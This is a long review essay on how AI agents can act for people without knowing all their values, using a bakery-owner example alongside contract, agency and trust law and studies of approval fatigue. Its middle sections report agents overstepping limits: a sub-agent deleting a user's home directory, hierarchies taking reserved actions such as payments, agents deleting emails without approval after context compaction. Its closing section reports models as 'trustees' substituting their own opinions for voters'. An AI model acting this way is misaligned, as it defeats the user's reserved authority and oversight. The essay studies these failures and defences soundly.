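As users gain experience, they approve fewer steps. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks they have moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that the most common type of user keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. The local view depends on principals supervising agents in roughly this way. This is easier to do with code, which a programmer can test by running it, than with something like staff morale.

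People often pay little attention to requests for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. Most are probably for routine commands, but when Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, earlier research reviewed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and don't always understand what they are approving.

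Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. This suggests that consultation works better for a few large choices than for many small ones, though it doesn't prove that people read plans carefully, since plans probably contain more to disagree with than single commands do. A bakery owner who gets forty approval requests a day could easily approve the one for fake reviews without noticing it, and she would be more likely to spot it in a one-page plan on Monday morning.

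She would also have more to lose than most current users. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which a bakery agent might do all day.

### Noticing a conflict without resolving it

The main objection to the local view is that an agent needs to know something about its owner's values to judge when to ask. In the rule above, both p and L depend on what the owner cares about, and the methods that use the rule start from estimates of those values. The agent that Dong and colleagues built needs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have, and a score for each action under each set. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model suggest what the user might want and then rate possible actions against each suggestion.

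These estimates can be very rough, though. In the café example, the agent put the chance that the owner strongly minds early starts at 30%, but it would have been right to ask at any figure from 4% to 94%. The agent would need to be almost certain how she feels to accept or decline the order without asking, but knowing that some people hate getting up early is enough for it to see that the question is worth asking.

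*CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. The system finds candidate questions, writes programs based on different possible answers, and checks whether the programs behave differently. If they do, the question matters, and the system can establish this without knowing the right answer. A bakery agent could likewise draft one plan for an owner who hates early starts and another for an owner who doesn't mind them. If the plans differed, it could ask her how she feels about early starts. The agent would first have to recognize that early starts might matter to her, but language models know enough about people in general to do that.

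They know much less about what is particular to one person. Suppose the owner buys her flour from a miller who lent her money when the shop nearly closed. The agent finds flour that is 6% cheaper and sees no conflict. Its estimate of p is close to zero, so it follows the rule and switches supplier without asking. A better rule would not help, because the agent has no reason to suspect that the miller matters to her.

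A regular check-in can catch mistakes the agent doesn't notice. If the agent changes the flour supplier, the owner reads about it on Friday and switches back. Between check-ins the agent can work from local priorities. A theorem about delegation gives conditions under which these are enough, though her preferences may change in the meantime. But a check-in comes too late for anything she can't undo, so the agent should ask before any large irreversible step, even if it can't think why she would object.

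## Bounded tasks, and whether splitting up a goal removes value judgments

The bakery owner could avoid many of these questions by giving an agent bounded tasks, such as finding three cafés that want a daily bread delivery or redesigning the price list, instead of asking it to grow the whole business. An agent that only redesigns a price list has little opportunity to ruin her sleep, so it doesn't need to know how much she values sleep.

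Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea at book length. Drexler expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, and objected to picturing it as a single mind with a single goal. Each service would perform some kind of task, and some would develop new services. Together they could eventually do whatever people wanted from a superintelligent agent, though no single system would pursue a long-term goal of its own.

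Drexler uses machine translation as his example of a bounded service. A system that translated everything well would have to know about sport, technical subjects and human motives, but its task would still be narrow, because it would only turn text in one language into text in another. The training data and scoring method determine what the system does, so nobody had to define translation formally to keep the task narrow. Similarly, an agent could use extensive knowledge of what people value to avoid offending them, without having the job of promoting everything they value. He suggested training models on news, fiction, court records and advice columns to predict which actions people would approve of, and using those models to check other systems' plans.

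However, he said that while it may be fairly easy to describe what people approve of in a self-driving car, it may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. For those tasks, he wrote, the classic problems of aligning AI with human values return, although models of approval would reduce some of them. One of his examples of an enormous risk is an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint. The bakery instruction is a small-scale example of the same problem.

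Yudkowsky wrote that no wish is safe if it is smaller than an entire human morality, but he has also worked on a way to ask for less. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasts two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A task-based AGI carries out short-term goals set by its users, while a "Sovereign" directs itself and makes long-term strategic plans. He wants an AI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. Its goal must therefore be one that it can finish with limited effort, such as "find three cafés" rather than the open-ended "find more cafés".

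### What the owner still has to specify

Setting the limits of each job requires knowing something about the person's values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an assistant with real-world tasks to stay within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope defines which "sub-goals the assistant may pursue", which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used, and, where necessary, "how to handle tradeoffs between them". It also specifies when the assistant must pause for clarification or approval, and a time after which it must stop until the user confirms a new scope. The assistant may not go beyond the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. The same limits apply if it passes work to a *sub-agent*, another agent that handles part of the job.

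In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London without mentioning a price. The assistant proposes a budget of $4,000, non-stop flights and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The user only has to send one short message, and a wrong figure would be easy to spot. But the $4,000 and the non-stop flights are guesses about how much this traveller would pay for comfort and time. OpenAI accepts that a scope has to contain such judgments, since it says a good one should "resolve the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that in ethics and values "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". A more capable model might find a cheaper flight, but it still couldn't deduce how much the user dislikes changing planes.

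People who give AI long projects already write limits of this kind. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution to choose a project that would take months. Each participant spent 20 minutes describing it for a new human colleague and 20 minutes describing it for an AI. The descriptions averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI. Participants gave the colleague a goal and reasons to care about it, but gave the AI output templates, lists of approved sources and rules about when to stop. One participant, who expected an AI to "steamroll right ahead", demanded a daily report on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next.

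A longer specification can still leave out important values. An engineer in the study worried that an AI told to "use a database" might pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain. He would trust a colleague to see that easy maintenance mattered more than sophistication. That is an exchange rate between two values, and a specification includes it only if the writer thinks of it. The participants never ran their specifications, so the study is evidence of what experienced users expected from 2025 models, but not of whether the longer instructions would have worked. Many participants wanted the AI to question the goal before starting. Petridis and colleagues suggest that it should produce a rough draft early so people can discover what they want.

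### Sharing out the owner's evenings

Suppose the bakery owner has one agent selling bread to cafés and another selling wedding cakes. The café agent books her for tastings and phone calls, and the cake agent books her to meet couples and do the decorating. Between them they can use 20 of her evening hours a week. If the café agent gets *a* hours, it brings in 100√a pounds a week, and if the cake agent gets *b* hours, it brings in 50√b. Because of the square roots, each extra hour brings in less than the one before.

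A little more time on the cafés earns 50/√*a* pounds an hour, and a little more on the cakes earns 25/√*b*. If the two rates differ, she can earn more by moving time to the job with the higher rate. The rates are equal when *a* is four times *b*, so the best split is 16 hours for the cafés and 4 for the cakes, which brings in 400 + 100 = £500. At that split, both rates are £12.50 an hour. If she caps each agent at 10 hours instead, she gets about £474, because the rates are then £15.81 an hour for the cafés and only £7.91 for the cakes.

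When both jobs produce money, an agent can find the best split without knowing anything about the owner. Suppose instead that the *b* hours are evenings out with her staff, which produce 50√b points of goodwill. The best split now depends on how much she values goodwill. If she would pay £1 for a point, it is still 16 and 4, but if she would pay £2, it is 10 and 10. Giving each job an equal share is therefore not neutral, because in this case it is right only for someone who values goodwill at £2 a point.

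The 20-hour budget already assumes a value judgment, which is that she should give up that many evening hours at all. In the café and cake example, if an hour of her evening is worth £20 to her, she would do best to work only about 7.8 hours a week. That would bring in £312.50, or £156 after subtracting £20 for each hour. On the same basis, the best split of 20 hours leaves her £100, and two caps of 10 hours leave £74. The two caps therefore lose her £26 a week compared with the best split, but even the best split loses her £56 compared with working 7.8 hours. The agents could coordinate perfectly and still never discover this larger mistake, because they have no information about what her evenings are worth.

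Economists have studied when someone can divide a total among groups and then leave each group to itself. They call this *two-stage budgeting*. Robert Strotz, in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree* (1957), described a household that first divides its income among categories such as food and clothing, and then decides separately which food to buy. The second stage works if the household's preferences have the form

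U = F(v₁(x₁), v₂(x₂), …)

where x₁ lists the amounts of everything in the first group, v₁ scores that group on its own, and F combines the groups' scores. In words, the exchange rate between two things in the same group must not depend on anything outside the group. This is less demanding than adding up separate scores for every attribute, because F lets one group as a whole affect how much another matters.

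A bakery can easily violate the condition. Suppose one agent handles promotions and another handles the staff rota. The promotions agent can either offer a Saturday discount or send out leaflets for the quiet weekdays. The owner would prefer the discount if two assistants were working on Saturdays. But if the rota agent has cut one of them, the discount would create a long queue and exhaust the owner, so she would prefer the leaflets. The promotions agent therefore can't spend its budget well without seeing the rota, however carefully the owner chose the amount.

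Setting the amounts is harder still. Strotz thought that a household could divide its income among the groups using a single price index for each, such as an average food price. W. M. Gorman showed in *Separable Utility and Aggregation* (1959) that this requires further conditions. It works, for example, if the household buys the things in each group in the same proportions whatever the group's budget. It can also work if the groups' scores add up and each score has a special mathematical form. Business spending often won't fit either case. With £100 a marketing agent might print leaflets, and with £5,000 it might replace the shopfront, so no single price describes what a pound of marketing buys. Whoever divides the money therefore needs to know something about the choices inside each group.

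A coordinator can collect much of that information through prices. George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe described a method for this in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (1960), for planning problems in which every relationship is linear. A central program allocates the resources that several departments share. It sets a price for each resource, and each department returns the plan that would do best at those prices. The central program then finds the best combination of the plans it has received, adjusts the prices and repeats the process until no department has a plan that would improve the total. The final price of a resource is its *shadow price*, the amount one more unit would add to the total.

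The same approach works for the evenings, even though the returns there are nonlinear. If the agents have to pay £10 for each of the owner's hours, the café agent requests 25 hours and the cake agent 6.25, which together exceed the 20 she has offered. At £15 they request 11.1 and 2.8, so some hours go unused. At £12.50 they request exactly 16 and 4. Neither agent needs to know anything about the other's work. But the £12.50 depends only on the returns and the 20-hour limit, so it measures what another hour would earn, which may be much less than the hour is worth to her.

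### Putting the judgment where the owner can make it

Someone who favours bounded tasks can accept all of this. Splitting up the goal moves the value judgments to other places, and the owner is better off if there are only a few such places and she can see them. The agents can work out the best plan for several budgets and let her choose:

| Evening hours a week | Cafés | Cakes | Brings in | Shadow price of an hour |
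|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | £250 | £25.00 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | £354 | £17.68 |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | £433 | £14.43 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | £500 | £12.50 |

She can pick a row without working out how much her evenings are worth to her, and the agents don't need to know why she picked it. If the first month exhausts her, she can move up a row. Picking a row is much easier than answering dozens of questions about imaginary gambles, and it's a choice she actually faces.

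But the table covers only money and hours. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why omissions matter. It considers a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured duties draws the worker's attention away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. When the duties compete strongly for the worker's attention, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage.

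An AI agent doesn't earn a wage, but the same reasoning applies if its training or instructions reward only the measured result. An agent with a sales target and a 10-hour cap will use all 10 hours, even if the last one produces almost no sales, because it isn't penalized for time under the cap. The owner can correct this by adding a penalty for each hour used, but she can't easily penalize the loss of staff goodwill, because nobody measures it.

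Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting duties that are easy to measure into one job and duties that are hard to measure into another, so that strong incentives in the first don't affect the second. The owner could let an agent shop around for electricity and packaging, while doing the rota herself.

Separate limits can also fail in combination. If four agents may each ask the staff for one late shift change a week, all four might ask the same assistant. That assistant would then have four shifts changed in a week, even though every agent kept to its limit. To prevent this, someone has to realize that the owner needs a limit for the whole business.

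Choosing subtasks requires a judgment about values. The owner who asks for café sales and wedding cakes has chosen to grow through evening work rather than by raising prices or opening a second shop. She could instead have an *orchestrating agent* split up the goal. This agent plans the work and distributes it to sub-agents, so it would make the most important decision for her. She should at least approve its list of bounded jobs before work starts. How far she can rely on this approval depends on the jobs' horizon, breadth, stakes and reversibility. A budget is the wrong tool for anything she would refuse to trade.

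### Limits that get lost along the way

A limit on a task is useful only if it reaches the agent that acts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *MasDrift* that in July 2026 someone asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. To study such failures, they wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparatory work but reserves certain actions. In one task, the agents should check and prepare supplier payments but must not send any until the user approves. Nobody attacks the agents or tries to mislead them.

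A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks on average, and agents that worked together as equals did so in 0.7%. When supervisors handed work down to sub-agents, the figure was 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. These hierarchies also completed 97.1% of the tasks, compared with about 86% for the other arrangements, so an owner who looked only at completion rates would choose the arrangement that most often exceeds its authority. More than 70% of the lost limits were dropped at the first handoff, where the lead agent restates the user's request.

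A lost or weakened limit can go unnoticed when the acting model is cautious. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the limit was missing or weaker for the acting agent in 44.7% of runs, but Sol took a reserved action in only about 1% of tasks in the hierarchies. That rate rose to 24.9% when Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work. Nano in every role averaged 9.4%, so the mixed team did worse than the weaker model alone. Companies have a financial reason to build mixed teams, and testing only Sol would not reveal the danger.

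On the technical side, a computer system may accept an action without any link to what the user allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an orchestrator may give a sub-agent only part of the task, and the sub-agent then uses a tool with credentials that identify the program but not the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget that travels with the work and limits such things as cost, irreversible effects and the number of handoffs. These limits can fall at each handoff but never rise. The surrounding software keeps the budget, so the agents can't renegotiate it.

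Xu and colleagues tested two defences. In one, each agent passed on permissions that it could narrow but not widen. This stopped the reserved actions, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that they blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary steps. The other defence compared every action with the user's original request. It reduced reserved actions for all the models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The tests used simulated tools, and the software automatically approved any request for confirmation. A real user could have prevented more reserved actions by refusing some requests.

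Limits can also disappear while one agent works alone for a long time. A language model can process only a certain amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. This is called *compaction*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

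Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern in seven models, using deliberately short summaries. No model broke a rule while it was in view, but after compaction the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a subset of five models, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the summary dropped it.

Violations rose by only 6 percentage points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, but by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation. For one of these rules, a $100 spending limit, they rose by 43 points. A cap on the owner's evening hours is this kind of rule. A model that has lost it can't reconstruct it from general knowledge about people, so compaction threatens the knowledge of her values that only she could supply.

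Summaries in everyday use seem to keep more. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next summary. Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps the information required to continue the task, but not always the information required to do it correctly.

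They also ran agents on long programming and research tasks. For the two models that could process the most text and had frequent compactions, compacting earlier or later made little difference to the scores, even though the summaries were losing rules. A principal who judged these agents by their output would have had little reason to suspect the loss. But the lost rules don't explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues saw in their own runs, because it began before the first compaction.

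The remedy is fairly simple for written rules. Chen put the rules back after every summary, and violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues stored the user's instructions separately from the summary and preserved over 90% of them, compared with 17% for ordinary summaries. The *Model Spec* recommends a similar structured record, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, which software can check and enforce. The owner's 20 hours would fit easily into such a record, but "Don't wear out the staff" would have to be a free-text note, and an agent would still have to judge whether a particular rota breaks it.

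## Legal and professional duties as a substitute for personal values

On the professional-duties view, an AI agent could act for a person without anything like a full model of their values, because its role would come with duties that settle much of what to do when the instructions run out. People have delegated open-ended jobs to other people this way for centuries. A trustee may invest a family's money for thirty years after a handful of meetings, guided by a trustee's duties where the family left no instructions. Similarly, the bakery owner could tell a human manager not to wear out the staff and expect him to know roughly what she meant. She could also leave him in charge for a month with a one-page contract.

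### How contracts work despite their gaps

Economists call a contract *complete* if it sets out what each side must do in every situation that could arise. Nobody can write one for a bakery manager, because nobody can foresee every broken oven, sick assistant and angry customer. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared incomplete contracts with an AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, because both cover only some of what the person being acted for cares about.

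Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because the reward takes no account of vases. A human worker would walk round it. His contract doesn't mention vases either, but he knows that his employer, his colleagues and, in a dispute, a court would expect him to take care. Lawyers call such unwritten requirements *implied terms*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI that can fill gaps in the same way, by working out what the surrounding law and culture imply.

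*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. A complete contract for a language model would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and reply. Even if someone could list every pair, they would still have to turn human values into numbers to set the rewards.

Implied terms are useful because they are mostly public. An agent can learn them once and use them for every principal, whereas it has to learn each person's exchange rates separately. They would also prevent several harms an agent might do while growing the bakery. Fake reviews and missing allergen labels are illegal in many countries, so the agent can rule them out without knowing anything about the owner. Employment law and local custom partly settle how much notice staff should get of a shift change. But neither settles whether this owner would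 be willing to start work at two in the morning, so the agent still has to ask her.

Duties also protect other people in ways that even a perfect model of her values might not. If she didn't care whether customers with allergies fell ill, an agent that served only her preferences would have no reason to print the allergen labels.

### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broadest case for building AI around roles. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to the common assumption that a utility function can represent what a person values and that an AI serves the person by maximising it, though they think this works for narrow jobs. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip usually knows how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort, so an AI can learn and use those weights.

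But weights learned in one context are a poor guide to another, and people's preferences change over the years. People may also be unable to rank some options at all. Utility theory doesn't solve these problems, because it only describes how to pursue preferences that someone already has. It also offers no test of whether those preferences are acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. In their sketch of that ideal, the assistant stays aware of how little it knows about the person and doesn't assume that what they want in one part of life holds in another. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand both and takes no side. It lets the person's values change without steering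 them. It also considers other people, so it might talk an angry user out of revenge and refuse to harm someone. If an investor offered 80,000 for 40% of the bakery, an agent like this would explain what the owner stands to gain and lose, and let her decide.

They argue that current training already works more like this than researchers' descriptions suggest. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. The raters mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they would want for themselves. The model is therefore learning a standard for assistants in general, although researchers usually describe the process as learning human preferences.

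Another proposal is to build agents that have preferences only within a context. A bakery agent of this kind would prefer a good rota to a bad one whether the owner had one shop or two, but it would have no preference between her having one shop and two, so it would have no reason to manoeuvre her into opening the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to engineer such gaps in an agent's preferences at scale. An agent told to grow the business would also leave the largest decision, whether to open a second shop, to the owner.

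Somebody has to set the standards for each role, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them. The traditional alternative is to add up everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if an AI and all the people it serves obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI prefers whatever they all prefer, its utility function must be

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

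where each U on the right belongs to one person and each w is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't settle the weights, and people are unlikely to agree on them. Rules are easier to agree on. The owner and her assistants could settle that the agent must publish rotas a week ahead, without ever deciding how her profit compares with one of their evenings.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. They treat that as separate from learning how to help someone who has those preferences. So an agent can perform a role instead of trying to maximise everything the principal values, but it has to learn some of those values to perform the role.

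### Agency law as a specification

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the law on what an agent owes its principal to an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, which is much like the bakery owner's instruction. A user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months on a retail web platform, without saying which methods are off limits, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may hand work to other agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a *fiduciary* relationship, in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A fiduciary must put the other person's interests first, so the law offers at least a starting point for deciding what the user left unspecified.

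The law usually relies on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to make people honour these duties. Employers, for example, pay bonuses, check on staff and sue those who cheat. Kolt argues that all three methods might fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match. He suggests new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make agents' activities visible and rules on who is liable for harm.

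Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use the law of agency as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for engineering that meets it. They think it is a mistake to apply the law directly to software. An *application programming interface* (API) is the fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. If the bank's API accepts payments from the bakery agent only up to £500, the agent can't exceed its authority, whereas a human manager with a company card could overspend. They also want agents to explain themselves, partly so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them.

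Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no counterpart to the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest, which is an important gap. AI agents need such rules because the companies that build them have interests. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that an AI system, unlike a human agent, has only the objectives people program into it, but those objectives can serve the company. An agent that books a two-week holiday in Bora Bora, one of Desai and Riedl's examples, could favour hotels that pay its maker a commission. A rule against undisclosed commissions would protect every traveller, and the agent could follow it without knowing whether a particular traveller prefers beaches or museums.

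LaCroix also argues that agents with the right objective can still go wrong when principal and agent know different things. The bakery owner can't see whether the agent compared three flour suppliers or only one, and the agent can't see that she looked exhausted on Thursday, which a human manager would notice. A loyal agent has a reason to find out what it doesn't know, but it still lacks that information.

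### General authority and express grants

American law on powers of attorney distinguishes between what an agent may decide and what it needs permission to do. A *power of attorney* is a document in which one person authorises another to act for them, often in case they become too ill to manage their affairs. Many states have adopted a model law, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act.

Under the Act, the principal doesn't have to write down any goals or values, and the authority stays valid for years unless the document sets an end date. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. The agent must also act in good faith and stay within the authority granted. The principal can't waive these three duties. Other duties, such as keeping records and avoiding conflicts of interest, apply unless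 the document changes them. An agent who meets all these duties isn't liable if the principal's property loses value.

A principal can grant an agent *general authority* to do everything the principal could do, including managing bank accounts, taxes, property, investments and a business. Some acts still require an express grant in the power of attorney. The list in the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) includes making a gift, creating or changing a trust, changing a beneficiary (such as the person who would receive a life insurance payment), and delegating the authority. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) also allows a court to grant the authority. Even an agent with an express power to make gifts can normally give each person no more than the annual federal limit on tax-free gifts. The drafters chose these acts because they put the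 principal's property and estate plans at risk.

This arrangement requires very little knowledge of the principal's values. An agent doesn't have to estimate how likely the principal is to want to give her brother 10,000. If the document doesn't mention gifts, the agent can't make one. A fixed list of reserved acts works even when the agent never suspects that something matters, as with the miller who once lent the bakery owner money. A similar list for business agents could cover loans, dismissals, long contracts and perhaps replacing any supplier the business has used for ten years. The rule on delegation would also be useful, because sub-agents often lose track of what the user reserved.

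But the existing list protects an estate, and the owner may care more about other things. When a principal is the sole owner of a business, such as a bakery, general authority lets the agent move it, change what it makes and how it advertises, and even sell it. An agent who knew that she loved the bakery would breach the duty to respect her expectations by selling it. Without that knowledge, the agent would have to consider her best interest, and a generous offer might seem to serve that. The Act's drafters sensibly recommend that principals write down any wishes that an outsider might think unwise, but this depends on the principal realising that a wish is unusual.

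### What a trustee still has to find out

Managing someone's savings for ten years is close to what trustees do, and American law gives them a general standard called the *prudent investor rule*. The Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025) requires a trustee to invest as a prudent investor would, with reasonable care, skill and caution. Courts assess each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a risky share can be acceptable if the rest balances it. The overall strategy must have risk and return aims "reasonably suited to the trust".

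A trustee can't tell what suits the trust without knowing something about the people it serves. Stimmel Law, a law firm, quotes the rule's drafters as calling the tradeoff between risk and return "the fiduciary's central consideration". The drafters listed eight circumstances for a trustee to consider, five of them about the economy, taxes and the portfolio. The other three are about the beneficiaries: what other resources they have, how much they need ready cash, steady income or growth, and whether some asset has special value to them. If one saver needs 60,000 for a house in year four and another is saving for old age, the same rule leads to different portfolios. The trustee needs the mathematics of risk to turn such facts into a portfolio, but can collect them in a short interview without asking about the saver's sleep or friendships.

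The standard is also a default. Under the Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, the terms of a trust can expand, restrict or eliminate it, and a trustee who reasonably relies on those terms isn't liable to the beneficiaries. A saver who refuses to own tobacco shares can forbid them in the terms. If she doesn't, a trustee who buys them for sound financial reasons has probably done nothing wrong, however much she would have minded. The default is based on what investors in general want from their money, which is a good guess for most savers and may be the best anyone could do without asking.

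### Guessing what a patient would want

When a patient can't say what they want, for example because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia, doctors often turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative. Surrogates generally start with *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If they know too little about the patient's wishes, they fall back on *best interests*, which means choosing what would be best for the patient based on things almost everyone cares about, such as relief from pain and the chance of recovery. The power of attorney rules follow the same order.

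Surrogates are not very good at substituted judgment, even though many have known the patient for decades. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want for imaginary illnesses and surrogates predicted their answers. Over nearly 20,000 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between yes and no. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than others, and neither did those who had already discussed treatment with the patient. In a randomised trial, *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001), some patients wrote down their wishes and some also discussed them with their surrogate. Neither step made the predictions more accurate.

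These illnesses were imaginary, and a family at a real bedside may know more, or may be too distressed to use what they know. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions about Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) found that surrogates' predictions were closer to what they would want for themselves than to what the patient wanted.

William Smucker and colleagues (2000) predicted elderly patients' treatment choices without knowing them personally, by assuming that each would want what most such patients want. These predictions were about as accurate as those of the surrogates the patients had chosen. This supports the use of professional defaults, but average accuracy doesn't show which patients the errors affect. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicts refusal is right 70% of the time but wrong about every patient who wants it.

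Several bioethicists hope that AI could do better by learning about the individual. Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", a language model trained further on a patient's own emails, posts and past medical decisions. They argued that it was technically feasible but had not built one. Victoria Nolan and colleagues (2024) gave language models 50 invented cases, each with a description of what the patient valued. Three experts rated how well the models' recommendations reflected those values, averaging about 3.6 out of 5. Real surrogates seldom get such a description, and because the patients were invented, nobody could check the recommendations against what they actually wanted.

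These results count against two of the rival views. If a spouse of forty years can't predict someone's answer to a fairly standard medical question, an agent is unlikely to work out a principal's whole set of values from her email. Relying on legal duties runs into a similar problem, because the law of powers of attorney puts the principal's own expectations first, and an agent that has to infer them is attempting the task that surrogates do badly.

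### Delegates and trustees

Falling back on a person's best interests also has a drawback, because somebody has to judge what those interests are. Political theorists have long debated whether elected representatives should make that judgment for their voters. A *delegate* votes as the voters would, while a *trustee*, in this sense, votes for what he thinks is good for them. Edmund Burke told his electors in Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his effort.

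Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both parts. GPT-4o wrote biographies of a hundred varied American voters, and four models then voted for them on policy questions. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well each person would fare after a yes and after a no, and voted for the option with the higher total. One way of adding up the scores was

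U = αs + (1 − α)l

where s is the short-term score, l is the long-term score and α is the weight on the short term. Suppose a new tax would give someone 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it would give 60 and 50. With α at 0.5, rejecting it wins by 55 to 50. With α at 0.2, the tax wins by 62 to 52. The trustee's vote can therefore depend on how much weight the person's future gets, which is something that people disagree about. In the experiment, the researchers tried a range of weights and didn't ask the voters, who were imaginary.

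On contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the trustees moved towards the models' default positions, which Fulay and colleagues measured by asking each model for its position without mentioning any voter.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

*Share of votes on contested issues that matched the model's own opinion, with the trustees weighted heavily towards the long term, from Fulay and colleagues.*

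Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The change was very uneven, and people whose views already resembled the models' lost little by having a trustee. Votes cast for Republican profiles matched the models' opinions 19% of the time under delegates and nearly 62% under trustees, while agreement for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

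Fulay and colleagues also included five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Three of the four models moved closer to the experts on these topics when they acted as trustees. GPT-4o mini didn't, mainly because its scores changed with the wording of the question. The researchers see the shift towards the experts as a benefit of trusteeship, but their evidence is weak because the models' own opinions already matched the experts' on all five topics. The trustees may have voted for the models' own opinions, as they did on immigration. And because a model invented the voters, the data don't show which votes would have been good for them.

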